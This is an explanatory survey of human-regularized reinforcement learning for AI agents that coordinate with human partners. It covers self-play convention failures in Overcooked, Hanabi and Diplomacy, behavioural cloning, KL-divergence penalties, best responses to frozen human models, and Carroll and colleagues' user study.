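# Human-regularized reinforcement learning for coordinating with human partners

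## Cooperative games, self-play and imitation

Human-regularized reinforcement learning trains artificial agents to work with people. The agent learns by trial and error, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but training also uses records of human play, either to build a simulated partner for the agent to practise with or to penalize the agent for departing from human behaviour. Researchers have developed these methods mostly in games, because a game's score measures how well a team worked together.

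*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows what can go wrong without such data. It introduces a cooking game in which two chefs, here a human and a computer-controlled agent, fill pots with onions and deliver the soup. In one example, the human stands near a dish dispenser and a pot of finished soup, while the agent faces another pot that still needs onions. The kitchen's layout makes the human better placed to fetch onions and the agent better placed to deliver, so the best plan is for the human to turn round and get an onion while the agent dishes up the soup. However, the human seems to be reaching for a dish. If the agent acts as though its partner always follows the best plan, it will keep heading for its own dish dispenser. Both chefs will then be after the same soup, and the other pot will stay unfilled.

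### Games with one shared score

The kitchen is a common-payoff game: every player receives the same reward, whatever each of them contributed. When a soup goes out, both chefs get 20 points, even if one of them did all the carrying. (Diplomacy, a board game that also figures in this research, mixes cooperation with competition and so falls outside the definition.)

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes one of the smallest possible common-payoff games. Two players each choose A or B without consulting each other. Both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. A and B could stand for walking clockwise or counterclockwise around a narrow kitchen, where either direction works if both chefs choose it. In this literature, a convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if the partners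 share it. The two conventions in this game are "always A" and "always B".

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The A/B game has only one situation, so the probability of choosing A, for instance 0.9, describes the whole policy.

Longer games have many situations, and the players may not see everything that matters. In a fully observed game, each player sees the entire state of the game, like a chef who can see every pot and counter. In a partially observed game, some of the state is hidden, as when card players hold cards that others cannot see. A policy for a partially observed game generally has to use the history of what the player has seen and done, because a hint from five turns ago may still be the only clue to a card. A partially observed game with a common payoff is called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or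 Dec-POMDP.

What the players try to maximize is the return, the sum of rewards over the game:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a 20-point soup delivered 100 steps from now counts for about 7.3 points. J(π₁, π₂) is the average return when the first player follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. Most of the remaining definitions specify which of the two policies an algorithm may change.

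Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise the return. An untrained chef moves at random, and when a sequence of moves happens to end in a delivered soup, the algorithm makes those moves more likely. Random moves seldom produce a soup, so Carroll and colleagues also gave their agents small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and reduced these rewards to zero as training went on.

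### Training with copies, testing with strangers

In self-play, one learning algorithm controls all the players, so an agent's partners are copies of itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the objective as choosing π₁ and π₂ together to maximise J(π₁, π₂). In the A/B game, self-play ends with both copies choosing A or both choosing B, and either outcome earns the perfect score of 10. The objective favours neither, so chance early in training decides which one the copies learn.

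Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. In the A/B game, if the first player comes from a run that settled on A and the second from a run that settled on B, the pair scores 0. If each run settles on A half the time, two independent runs agree half the time, so the average cross-play score is 5, compared with a self-play score of 10. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, call this difference the SP-XP gap and use it as an easily computed indication of how an agent will perform with unfamiliar partners. The reasoning is that an agent that cannot cooperate with another agent trained by the same method is unlikely to do better with a person.

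Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without practising together first, roughly as two drivers do when they meet at an unmarked junction. Some papers use the term more narrowly. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for partners trained by the same algorithm and uses "ad-hoc teamplay" when the partner may be anyone, including a human. A method can be good at the narrow task without being good at the broad one, so it matters which one a paper tests.

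### Learning from recorded play

Behavioural cloning (BC) uses supervised learning to train a network on recorded games to predict the action a person took in each situation. The resulting BC policy plays by choosing actions with the probabilities it predicts. If people chose A in 90 out of 100 recorded rounds, the policy chooses A with probability 0.9.

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the policy gave to the action the person took. For these records, the loss is 0.325 when the policy is set to 0.9, the best setting, and 0.693 when it is set to 0.5. The loss does not depend on the score, so if people blunder in one game in ten, a policy that blunders just as often will fit the records best.

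A BC policy is one example of a human model, which is any learned or hand-built policy that stands for a person during training. (A human proxy is a simulated person too, but researchers hold it back from training and use it only as a partner in tests.)

A best response is the policy π₁ that earns the most, as measured by J(π₁, π₂), when the partner's policy π₂ is held fixed. Against a partner who chooses A nine times in ten, always choosing A earns 9 on average. Copying the partner's habits earns only 8.2, because both players choose A in 81% of rounds and both choose B in 1%. Imitating people and responding well to them are therefore different goals, even in a game this small. The self-play agent that happened to settle on B would earn 1 with this partner.

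Computing a best response is simpler than training two agents at once. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, observe that a partner with a fixed policy counts as part of the environment, which leaves an ordinary single-agent problem. They use the name BR-BC for an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed BC partner. Carroll and colleagues call theirs PPO_BC, after proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. A best response is guaranteed to be best only with the simulated partner, so "always A" is the wrong policy if the real person chooses B more than half the time.

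### Measuring distance from human play

The other use of human data keeps the agent's own policy close to an anchor policy, a human-imitating policy that the agent pays a penalty for departing from. That requires a number for how far apart two policies are, and the common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same actions,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

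where the sum runs over all actions a. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Let the human policy be A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and let the agent choose each with probability 0.5. With the human policy first:

KL(human‖agent) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

With the agent first:

KL(agent‖human) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

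Both lines use the same two policies, but the answers differ because the first distribution supplies the weights. The first answer also equals the difference between the two cross-entropy losses given earlier, 0.693 and 0.325. Behavioural cloning therefore already minimizes a KL divergence in which the human policy comes first.

The order matters much more when one policy gives an action zero probability. If the agent always chooses A, KL(agent‖human) is ln(1/0.9), or only 0.105, because the agent never does anything that people rarely do. But KL(human‖agent) is infinite, because people sometimes choose B and the agent never does. (Neural networks normally give every action some probability, so in practice the figure is large but finite.) Putting the human policy first therefore penalizes an agent for dropping actions that people take, while putting the agent first penalizes it for taking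 actions that people don't. Dizdarević and colleagues put the BC policy first in their penalty.

In self-play in the A/B game, both conventions earn 10, but subtracting the penalty KL(agent‖human) from the score breaks the tie. "Always A" now scores about 9.9, and "always B", whose divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, scores about 7.7, so the convention that people favour scores higher. A penalty weight, usually written λ, sets how strongly the divergence counts against the reward. Dizdarević and colleagues keep λ between 0 and 1 and give the game objective the remaining weight, 1 − λ, whereas Hu, Wu and colleagues set λ as high as 10 in part of their method, so values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

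### Overcooked-AI

Carroll and colleagues based their kitchen, now known as *Overcooked-AI*, on the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs move about a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns the team 20 points. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. At every timestep each chef takes one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the chef is facing. For example, interacting with a dispenser picks up an item, and interacting with an empty counter puts down whatever the chef is carrying. In the 2019 experiments a game lasted 400 timesteps, and the team tried to serve as many soups as possible. That version used only onions, while the current release allows more varied recipes with up to three ingredients in a soup.

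A layout fixes where the counters, pots, dispensers, serving area and starting positions are. The original five differ a good deal in what they ask of a pair:

| Layout | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving without collisions in a tight shared space. Either chef can do every job. |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each chef does what their position favours. The opening scene comes from this layout. |
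| Coordination Ring | Travelling round a loop between opposite corners, which goes smoothly only if both chefs circulate in the same direction. |
| Forced Coordination | Planning jointly. Neither chef can serve a dish alone, and collisions are not an issue. |
| Counter Circuit | Finding a less obvious plan: passing onions across the central counter is quicker than carrying them round it. |

*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) still evaluate agents on all five layouts. The game suits the study of human partners because both chefs see the whole kitchen, so coordination problems come from how the partner behaves, not from missing information. The chefs also have to coordinate both who does which job and who steps aside.

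### Two-player Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards facing their partner.

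On each turn a player does one of three things.

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all of the partner's cards that match it. This uses up one of the team's hint tokens, of which there are eight at the start.
- Discard a card. This recovers a token, and the player draws a replacement. Discarding is allowed only when the team has fewer than eight tokens.
- Play a card. If it is the next one needed in its colour, it joins the stack, and a completed stack also returns a token if the team is short of eight. If it doesn't fit, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives. Either way the player draws a new card.

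The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and each player has taken one last turn. The score is one point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, though some shuffles make 25 impossible. A team that loses all three lives scores 0, however many cards it had played. Bard and colleagues note that in much of the earlier research, such teams kept the points for cards already on the stacks, so older averages are not always comparable with newer ones.

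Each hint uses a token, and Bard and colleagues put the maximum at 29 hints per game. Because a hint reveals either a colour or a rank, that is too few to fully identify the 25 cards the team wants to play, so good players infer more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose a player learns only that one of their cards is red. Taken literally, the hint does not show whether the card is safe to play. But the partner used a scarce token to give it, most likely because the card can be played on the red stack now. Another pair could just as well agree that a colour hint means "keep this one".

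Hanabi is a good test of coordination with human partners because the score depends heavily on how partners interpret each other's actions, and the rules don't specify those interpretations. People who play regularly have their own conventions, which an agent trained only through self-play has no way to learn.

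## Why agents trained with themselves fail with people

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, treat a convention as one of several Nash equilibria in a coordination game. A set of policies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can earn more by changing policy while the others keep theirs. In the A/B game, both players choosing A is an equilibrium because a player who switched to B alone would earn 0 instead of 10. Both choosing B is an equilibrium for the same reason. Two conventions π and π′ are incompatible if the pair (π₁, π′₂), in which each player follows a different convention, is not an equilibrium.

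Lerer and Peysakhovich produced incompatible conventions in a traffic simulation. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for each collision. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and both kinds of group did well. But when the researchers put an agent from one kind of group among nine from the other, it earned much less, although it drove as well as before.

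A self-play score measures only how well an agent does with partners who share its convention. Its score with other partners can be far lower. In the paper that introduced Other-Play, Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, then the leading reinforcement learning method for the game. They used four network designs, with three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, and 2.52 with one another.

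### What a partner's mistake costs

People also make mistakes, which help the agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees. In each, the agent chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right.

In the competitive game, the human tries to minimize the agent's payoff. The agent calculates that if it goes right, the human's best reply is to go left, which gives the agent 3. That is more than the agent is guaranteed if it goes left, so it goes right. The human then mistakenly goes right too, and the agent gets 7.

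In the cooperative game, the agent and the human receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because that leads to the best payoff, 8, if the human then goes right. But the human mistakenly goes left, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

The difference comes from how the agent values its own moves. Let u(a, b) be its payoff when it plays a and the human replies with b. In the competitive game, the agent values a at the minimum of u(a, b) over all replies, so a reply it didn't predict will give it at least the payoff it expected. In the cooperative game, it values a at the maximum, so an unpredicted reply will give it the expected payoff or less.

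A cooperative agent therefore needs to know how likely the mistake is. Suppose going right in the second game earned 5 whatever the human did. If the human finds the best reply with probability q, going left earns 8q + (1 − q), or 1 + 7q, on average. That beats 5 only if q is above 4/7, or about 57%. An agent trained only with a skilled copy of itself has learned to act as though q were 1.

### How self-play settles on a convention

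Coordination can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Hu and colleagues describe a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They score a point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Because they can't tell the levers apart, they can do no better than choose at random, which earns 0.1 points on average.

Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Two strangers who each pick at random from the other nine levers will match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If both pick the 0.9-point lever, they get 0.9 points every time. So the lever worth the least is by far the best choice for two people who haven't met.

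Self-play leads agents to a different lever. Suppose that, by chance, an untrained agent pulls the fourth lever, one of those that pay 1, with probability 0.12 and each of the others with probability 0.098. Its partner is a copy with the same probabilities. Pulling the fourth lever then earns 0.12 on average, any other lever that pays 1 earns 0.098, and the odd lever earns 0.088. Training makes the fourth lever more likely, which raises its average payoff further, until both copies pull it every time and score 1. Another run might start with a slight preference for the seventh lever and settle on that one. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 random seeds, self-play agents scored the full point in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

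Real levers would probably be easier for two people, who might both go for the leftmost one. Hu and colleagues point to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on such focal points, including the question of where to meet a friend you have lost in New York City. People solve these problems using shared background that is nowhere in the rules. (Other-Play, a training method that uses no human data, does find the 0.9 lever, but it can do so because that lever differs in its payoff.)

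### "Red" for "play your newest card"

Hanabi agents develop far more elaborate conventions. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a pair of agents that together averaged 24.17 points under the older, more lenient scoring rule and got a perfect score in almost 60% of games. The researchers read through the games and found that when one agent hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card next in more than 80% of cases, whatever colour that card was.

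The code lets a single hint show that a newly drawn card is safe to play. This would normally take more than one hint, because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information the agents had about their hands came from conventions, rather than from the literal content of hints or from counting visible cards.

The choice of colours, however, is arbitrary. Swapping colours doesn't change the game of Hanabi, so any of the ten possible pairs would have worked as well as red and yellow. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) mentions that human players could adopt codes of this kind, in which a colour stands for a position in the hand, if they explicitly agreed on them beforehand.

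Without such an agreement, people follow other habits. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives the examples of hinting at playable cards where possible and discarding unidentified cards from oldest to newest. Foerster and colleagues' agents mostly played and discarded the newest card.

A person might hold a playable blue 1 as their newest card and a red 4 as their middle card while the red stack is empty. The agent hints "red" to get the person to play the blue 1. The person sees that the hint points to the middle card, assumes that this is the card to play, and loses a life. Likewise, if the person hints "red" because the agent's middle card is playable, the agent will probably play its newest card instead.

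Hu and colleagues measured how mismatches like these affect play with people. They recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, and had each play one game with a strong self-play agent. The agent averaged 23.99 points with itself but only 9.15 with the club members, and 85% of the games with them ended with the loss of all three lives. Those games would have scored 0 under the stricter rule.

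This agent had also averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Its conventions were therefore fairly consistent across training runs, but people still couldn't follow them. A high cross-play score, at least between near-identical agents, is weak evidence that an agent will coordinate well with people, though a low score is still a bad sign.

### Why more computation does not solve the problem

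Agents trained through self-play have beaten the best human players at chess and Go. But Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that when a game involves cooperation, even infinite computation would not guarantee that such agents play well with people. Their argument builds on Lerer and Peysakhovich's and can be set out in five steps.

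1. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium of the game.
2. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium will do.
3. A cooperative game may have a great many incompatible equilibria, and people may use only a few of them.
4. The self-play objective, J(π₁, π₂), depends on the rules of the game and on the two policies in training. It contains nothing about which equilibrium people use.
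5. More computation can bring the policies closer to the maximum of that objective, but it cannot add information that the objective lacks.

The second step rests on two properties of equilibrium policies in two-player zero-sum games, which Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) single out in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. The policies have a worst-case guarantee, and they are interchangeable. Suppose the first player's policy from one equilibrium guarantees an average of at least v against any opponent, and the second player's policy from another equilibrium holds any opponent to an average of at most v. When these two policies meet, the first player averages exactly v and neither player can do better by changing policy, so the pair is also an equilibrium. Equilibria in these games are therefore never incompatible by Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition.

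Lerer and Peysakhovich illustrate the third step with a small language game. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. The speaker can use any of the 20 symbols for the first landmark, any of the remaining 19 for the second and any of the remaining 18 for the third, which makes 6,840 equally good codes. If training is equally likely to end with any of them, the chance that it ends with the code a particular stranger uses is 1 in 6,840, however long training goes on. Bakhtin and colleagues use English as their example, since two agents that invented a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at it.

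Self-play might still produce an agent that works well with people in a particular game, even though it isn't guaranteed to. This depends largely on how many conventions the game allows. Traffic has two main ones, driving on the left and driving on the right, so an agent that picked one at random would match other drivers half the time. If one solution is clearly better than the rest, people and self-play agents might both find it.

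Agents trained with themselves might not learn the most rewarding strategy. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a game in which an agent earns 1 point for stepping on a plant, while two agents that step on a stag at the same moment earn 5 each. An agent that reaches the stag alone gets nothing. The agents didn't learn to hunt together in any of the ordinary self-play runs. Early in training, a partner rarely arrives at the right moment, so hunting earns less than gathering plants, and the agents stop hunting before they get good at it. Paired with a person who heads for the stag, such an agent would miss the larger reward.

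Researchers disagree somewhat about whether people play an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group an agent joins has settled on one, so the agent only needs to learn which one. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption because people often play suboptimally. If they are right, an agent could learn every human convention and still plan badly, because it would expect people to follow those conventions without error.

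### Dota and Capture the Flag

OpenAI Five, a well-known system that played the team video game *Dota 2*, seems to contradict the claim that agents trained with themselves fail with people. It trained with copies of itself controlling every character. In 2019, OpenAI let people take over some of the characters on the system's team. The company had assumed this would require dedicated training and was very surprised by how well it worked without any. Testers said they felt supported by their AI teammates.

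*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports something similar for Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. People beat a team of two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then their win probability was 5%. The researchers took this as a sign that their agents could cooperate with teammates they had never played with.

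Carroll and colleagues reply that the agents' individual ability may account for these results. Jaderberg and colleagues' measurements partly support this. Their agents hit opponents with 80% of their shots, compared with 48% for people, and responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds instead of 559. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the agents' success, because they still won more often than people did when the researchers reduced their accuracy to roughly the human level. But a teammate that aims well and reacts quickly is valuable even if it ignores its partner completely. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination layout, by contrast, neither chef can serve a dish alone, so fast reactions can't make up for a failure to cooperate.

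Bakhtin and colleagues note that *Dota 2* is a contest between two teams whose members share all their information, which makes it equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game. This explains why self-play could produce a strong team of five, but not why the team still worked after people joined it, because the equivalence depends on counting each team as a single player. The testers' experience is evidence that conventions matter less in some games than in others, although impressions of a teammate are a weaker measure than scores.

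For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues also departed from plain self-play by training 30 agents together on maps generated at random for each game, so no agent could rely on one partner's habits or one map's shortcuts. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, and they acknowledge that a single agent trained on many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones people use.

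### People can adapt

People who play with an odd partner for a few minutes start to work around it. Carroll and colleagues saw this in Overcooked. In Cramped Room, their self-play agents always carried a finished soup to the serving area by the same route, even when a person was standing in the way, so people learned to move. In Coordination Ring, the agents generally played as if traffic would flow in one direction for any given part of the job, and they kept colliding with a person who came the other way until the person gave in.

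The researchers suspect this is one reason self-play agents did less badly with people than with a simulated human that couldn't adapt. So tests with a fixed simulated partner may exaggerate the problem.

However, people can't always adapt to an agent. Adapting is harder in Hanabi than in Overcooked, where a person can see the chef's route and the chef repeats it with every soup. A Hanabi player who misreads a hint may lose one of only three lives, and often can't tell afterwards what the hint meant. People also can't always make up for what the agent fails to do. In Overcooked's Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and stood waiting for a person to deliver soup from it while that person was busy filling the bottom one.

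### DORA, an expert with its own conventions

Diplomacy offers a test in a much larger game. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" version, they can't send each other messages.

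In Diplomacy, a support order has to name the exact move it supports. If Germany's army in Munich supports a French move from Paris to Burgundy and the French army goes elsewhere, the support is wasted. Two players who would both gain from an alliance therefore still have to choose the same attack and the same unit to lead it. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) reports that people have developed ways of signalling through their orders, such as supporting someone's unit to offer an alliance or ordering a convoy to Switzerland to propose a draw.

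Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, built DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy entirely through self-play. One of its neural networks estimates how well each player is likely to do from a given position, and a second proposes plausible orders. Each turn, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders and plays its part in it. The results become training targets for both networks. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so the training procedure also changes the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time to look for good sets that the second network missed.

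The researchers first trained DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. In 26 games against top human players, it averaged 78% after a correction for luck. But an agent trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time. The worst-case guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium, and DORA's was approximate.

With seven players, alliances matter, and the results are very different. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another. If all seven were equally good, each would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. DipNet, an agent from Paquette and colleagues, imitates human players. SearchBot uses networks trained on human games to search one turn ahead.

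| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

Strength alone doesn't seem to explain why six DORAs easily beat any outsider. A stronger player should also do well as the outsider, but DORA got less than an equal share of the score when it played against six SearchBots. It got more than an equal share against six DipNets, which are weak opponents, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much against them.

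The last two rows are the clearest evidence that conventions caused the poor results. Both agents came from the same algorithm and differed only in the random seed, so a large difference in skill is unlikely, yet each did badly among copies of the other. No people took part in the seven-player games, so the evidence about human play is indirect. When Bakhtin and colleagues started from networks trained on human games instead of randomly initialized networks, their agent averaged 36.3% among six SearchBots.

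## Training a partner for a model of human behaviour

Unlike self-play, BR-BC trains an agent with a partner that plays at least roughly like a person. Researchers record pairs of people playing together and train a BC policy on the recordings. They then freeze this policy and use reinforcement learning to train an agent to get as much reward as possible when playing with it.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked in 2019, and later researchers have continued to use it as a baseline for agents trained on human data. One example is *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), in which 80 people played with nine agents.

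### From recorded games to a frozen partner

Carroll and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Pairs played all five layouts, in games of about 1,200 timesteps. The researchers discarded games that ended early and games with very low scores, which they describe as roughly below what one person could have earned alone. That left 12 to 17 usable games per layout.

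| Layout | Usable games | Minimum score to keep a game | Timesteps over which training moved from self-play to the BC partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | 220 | 0.5 to 3 million |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | 280 | 1 to 7 million |
| Coordination Ring | 16 | 150 | 2 to 6 million |
| Forced Coordination | 12 | 160 | No self-play |
| Counter Circuit | 15 | 180 | 1 to 4 million |

The researchers randomly split each layout's games into two groups and trained separate BC policies on each group. They used a policy from one group as the agent's training partner and a policy from the other as the human proxy, which was paired with the agent only in tests.

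Each two-person game provides two single-player records. Even so, there were only about 36,000 timesteps of play per layout, shared between the two groups, which is very little for training a neural network. Carroll and colleagues therefore gave the BC network 64 hand-chosen facts about each situation, such as the relative position of the nearest onion and the nearest pot, instead of the complete picture of the kitchen that the reinforcement learning agents received. They also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, another way of learning from demonstrations, but the resulting models performed worse.

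The BC policies sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other over and over. A hand-written rule fixed this by making a policy act at random once it had spent three timesteps in the same position.

The researchers trained five BC policies on each group of games and picked one from each by hand, so that the human proxy scored slightly higher than the training partner. They reasoned that a BC policy usually plays worse than the people it imitates, so the proxy, which stands in for real people, should be a little better than the training partner. Most of the BC policies scored about as well as an average person when paired with themselves in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

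### Training with the frozen partner

A frozen partner can count as part of the kitchen. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that situation s leads to situation s′ when the agent takes action a and its partner takes action b. With the BC policy as the partner, the agent faces a single-player game in which

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_BC(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the partner's actions b. If the BC partner steps into a gap between two counters 30% of the time, the learning algorithm treats that gap like a door that is shut 30% of the time. It doesn't need to know that another chef is responsible. Carroll and colleagues could therefore train the agent with ordinary PPO.

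Training with the BC partner from the start worked badly in most layouts. A competent partner can deliver soups without help, so the agent earned rewards before it had learned to do anything useful, and it often never learned. Carroll and colleagues solved this by starting with self-play and shifting gradually to the BC partner. In Cramped Room, the agent played only with itself for the first 500,000 timesteps, and the share of self-play then fell linearly to zero at 3 million. Forced Coordination needed no self-play phase because the BC partner couldn't score there without the agent's help.

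This procedure uses human data only to train the partner. The agent is trained to maximize J(π₁, π_BC), which doesn't penalize π₁ for departing from human play. In the A/B game, the best response to the BC partner is to choose A every time, even though people don't play that way. The agent could also learn a habit that no person has ever had, as long as the habit earned points with the BC partner. It can therefore play better than the people in the recordings, but it can also exploit mistakes that the BC policy makes and people don't.

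### Results with the human proxy

Carroll and colleagues compared the BR-BC agent with three others: a self-play agent, the BC policy playing as the agent instead of as the partner, and an agent from population-based training (PBT). In PBT, several agents train with one another, and here the population was three agents with the same network design. After each round of training, a copy of the best agent replaced the worst, with random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

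Each agent played 400-timestep games with the human proxy. The researchers also trained a "gold standard" agent with the human proxy itself. This agent had the right model of its test partner, so its score indicates roughly how well an agent could do with that partner.

The self-play and PBT agents scored far less with the proxy than with their usual partners, and they struggled to match even the BC policy. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because the proxy plays worse than a trained agent. But the gold standard agent scored much higher with the same partner, so an agent with an accurate model of its partner could recover most of what the self-play agents lost.

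The BR-BC agent outscored the self-play and PBT agents and came closer to the gold standard. Carroll and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to inaccuracies in the BC partner as a model of the proxy. The BC policy usually scored between the BR-BC agent and the agents trained without human data, so imitating people helped, but less than learning to respond to them did.

This test favoured BR-BC because the practice partner and the proxy learned from the same pool of players, using the same method and the same 64 features. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the two were very likely more similar to each other than either was to a real person.

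### Planners, and a loop

The researchers repeated the comparison with agents that plan instead of learning by trial and error. Planning takes so much computation that they could test only two layouts. They ran games of 100 timesteps and multiplied the scores by four.

The coupled planner computed a near-optimal joint plan for both chefs, took the first step of its own part, observed what its partner did, and planned again. Two of these planners together outscored a pair of self-play agents. The planner did much worse with the human proxy, largely because it planned as if its partner would move perfectly, and the proxy was much slower.

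Before each move, another planner used a model of its partner to predict what the partner would do, and planned its own actions around the prediction. It did well when the model was an exact copy of the proxy, but often earned little or no reward when the model was the BC partner from training.

The planner failed because the chefs got stuck in loops. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers had every policy always take its most probable action. When a wrong prediction by the planner brought both chefs back to where they had started, they made the same choices again, often until the game ended. The BR-BC agent had the same imperfect model of the proxy but avoided this problem. It had trained with a partner that sometimes varied its actions, and a chance movement by either chef can break a loop. An agent can therefore do worse with an imperfect human model than with none, depending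 on how it uses the model.

### The study with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent (self-play, PBT or BR-BC), so about 20 people played with each kind.

BR-BC scored higher than both other agents in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than chance would explain, showed a significant effect of agent type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, corrected for the number of comparisons, BR-BC did better than self-play (p = .01) and PBT (p < .01).

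These figures leave out 41 games, which the researchers removed after inspecting the games by hand. Of these, 15 were with PBT agents, 11 with self-play agents and 15 with BR-BC agents. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, people watched the agent or got in its way instead of cooking. The participants knew they were playing with an AI, and the researchers suspected that some were trying to find its limits.

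The result is weaker when the analysis includes all the data. The effect of agent type falls to F(2,250) = 4.10, which corresponds to a p of about .018, although Carroll and colleagues again report p < .01. BR-BC still beats PBT (p < .01), but its advantage over self-play is just short of significance (p = .06). Excluding people who weren't trying to cook is defensible, particularly as the researchers had also removed very poor games from the training data. But an agent in ordinary use would meet such people too, and the evidence that BR-BC is better than self-play depends partly on leaving them out.

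An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published Carroll and colleagues' paper, noted that the error bars were clearly separate in only two layouts. The overall test combines all five layouts, so it gives little evidence about any one of them. Another reviewer worried about learning effects in the training data, because everyone seemed to have played the layouts in the same order. The study with 60 people used that order too. People therefore had more practice by the time they reached the later layouts, which makes layouts harder to compare but doesn't favour any one agent.

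The agents in the human study also differed slightly from those in the final simulations. Carroll and colleagues found better training settings after the study and updated the simulations, but didn't repeat the study.

### Where the human model helped

Carroll and colleagues suggest that BR-BC needs both a good human model and successful reinforcement learning. They had both in Cramped Room, in Coordination Ring and in one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages. In those settings, people scored higher with the BR-BC agent than with a self-play agent, a PBT agent or another person.

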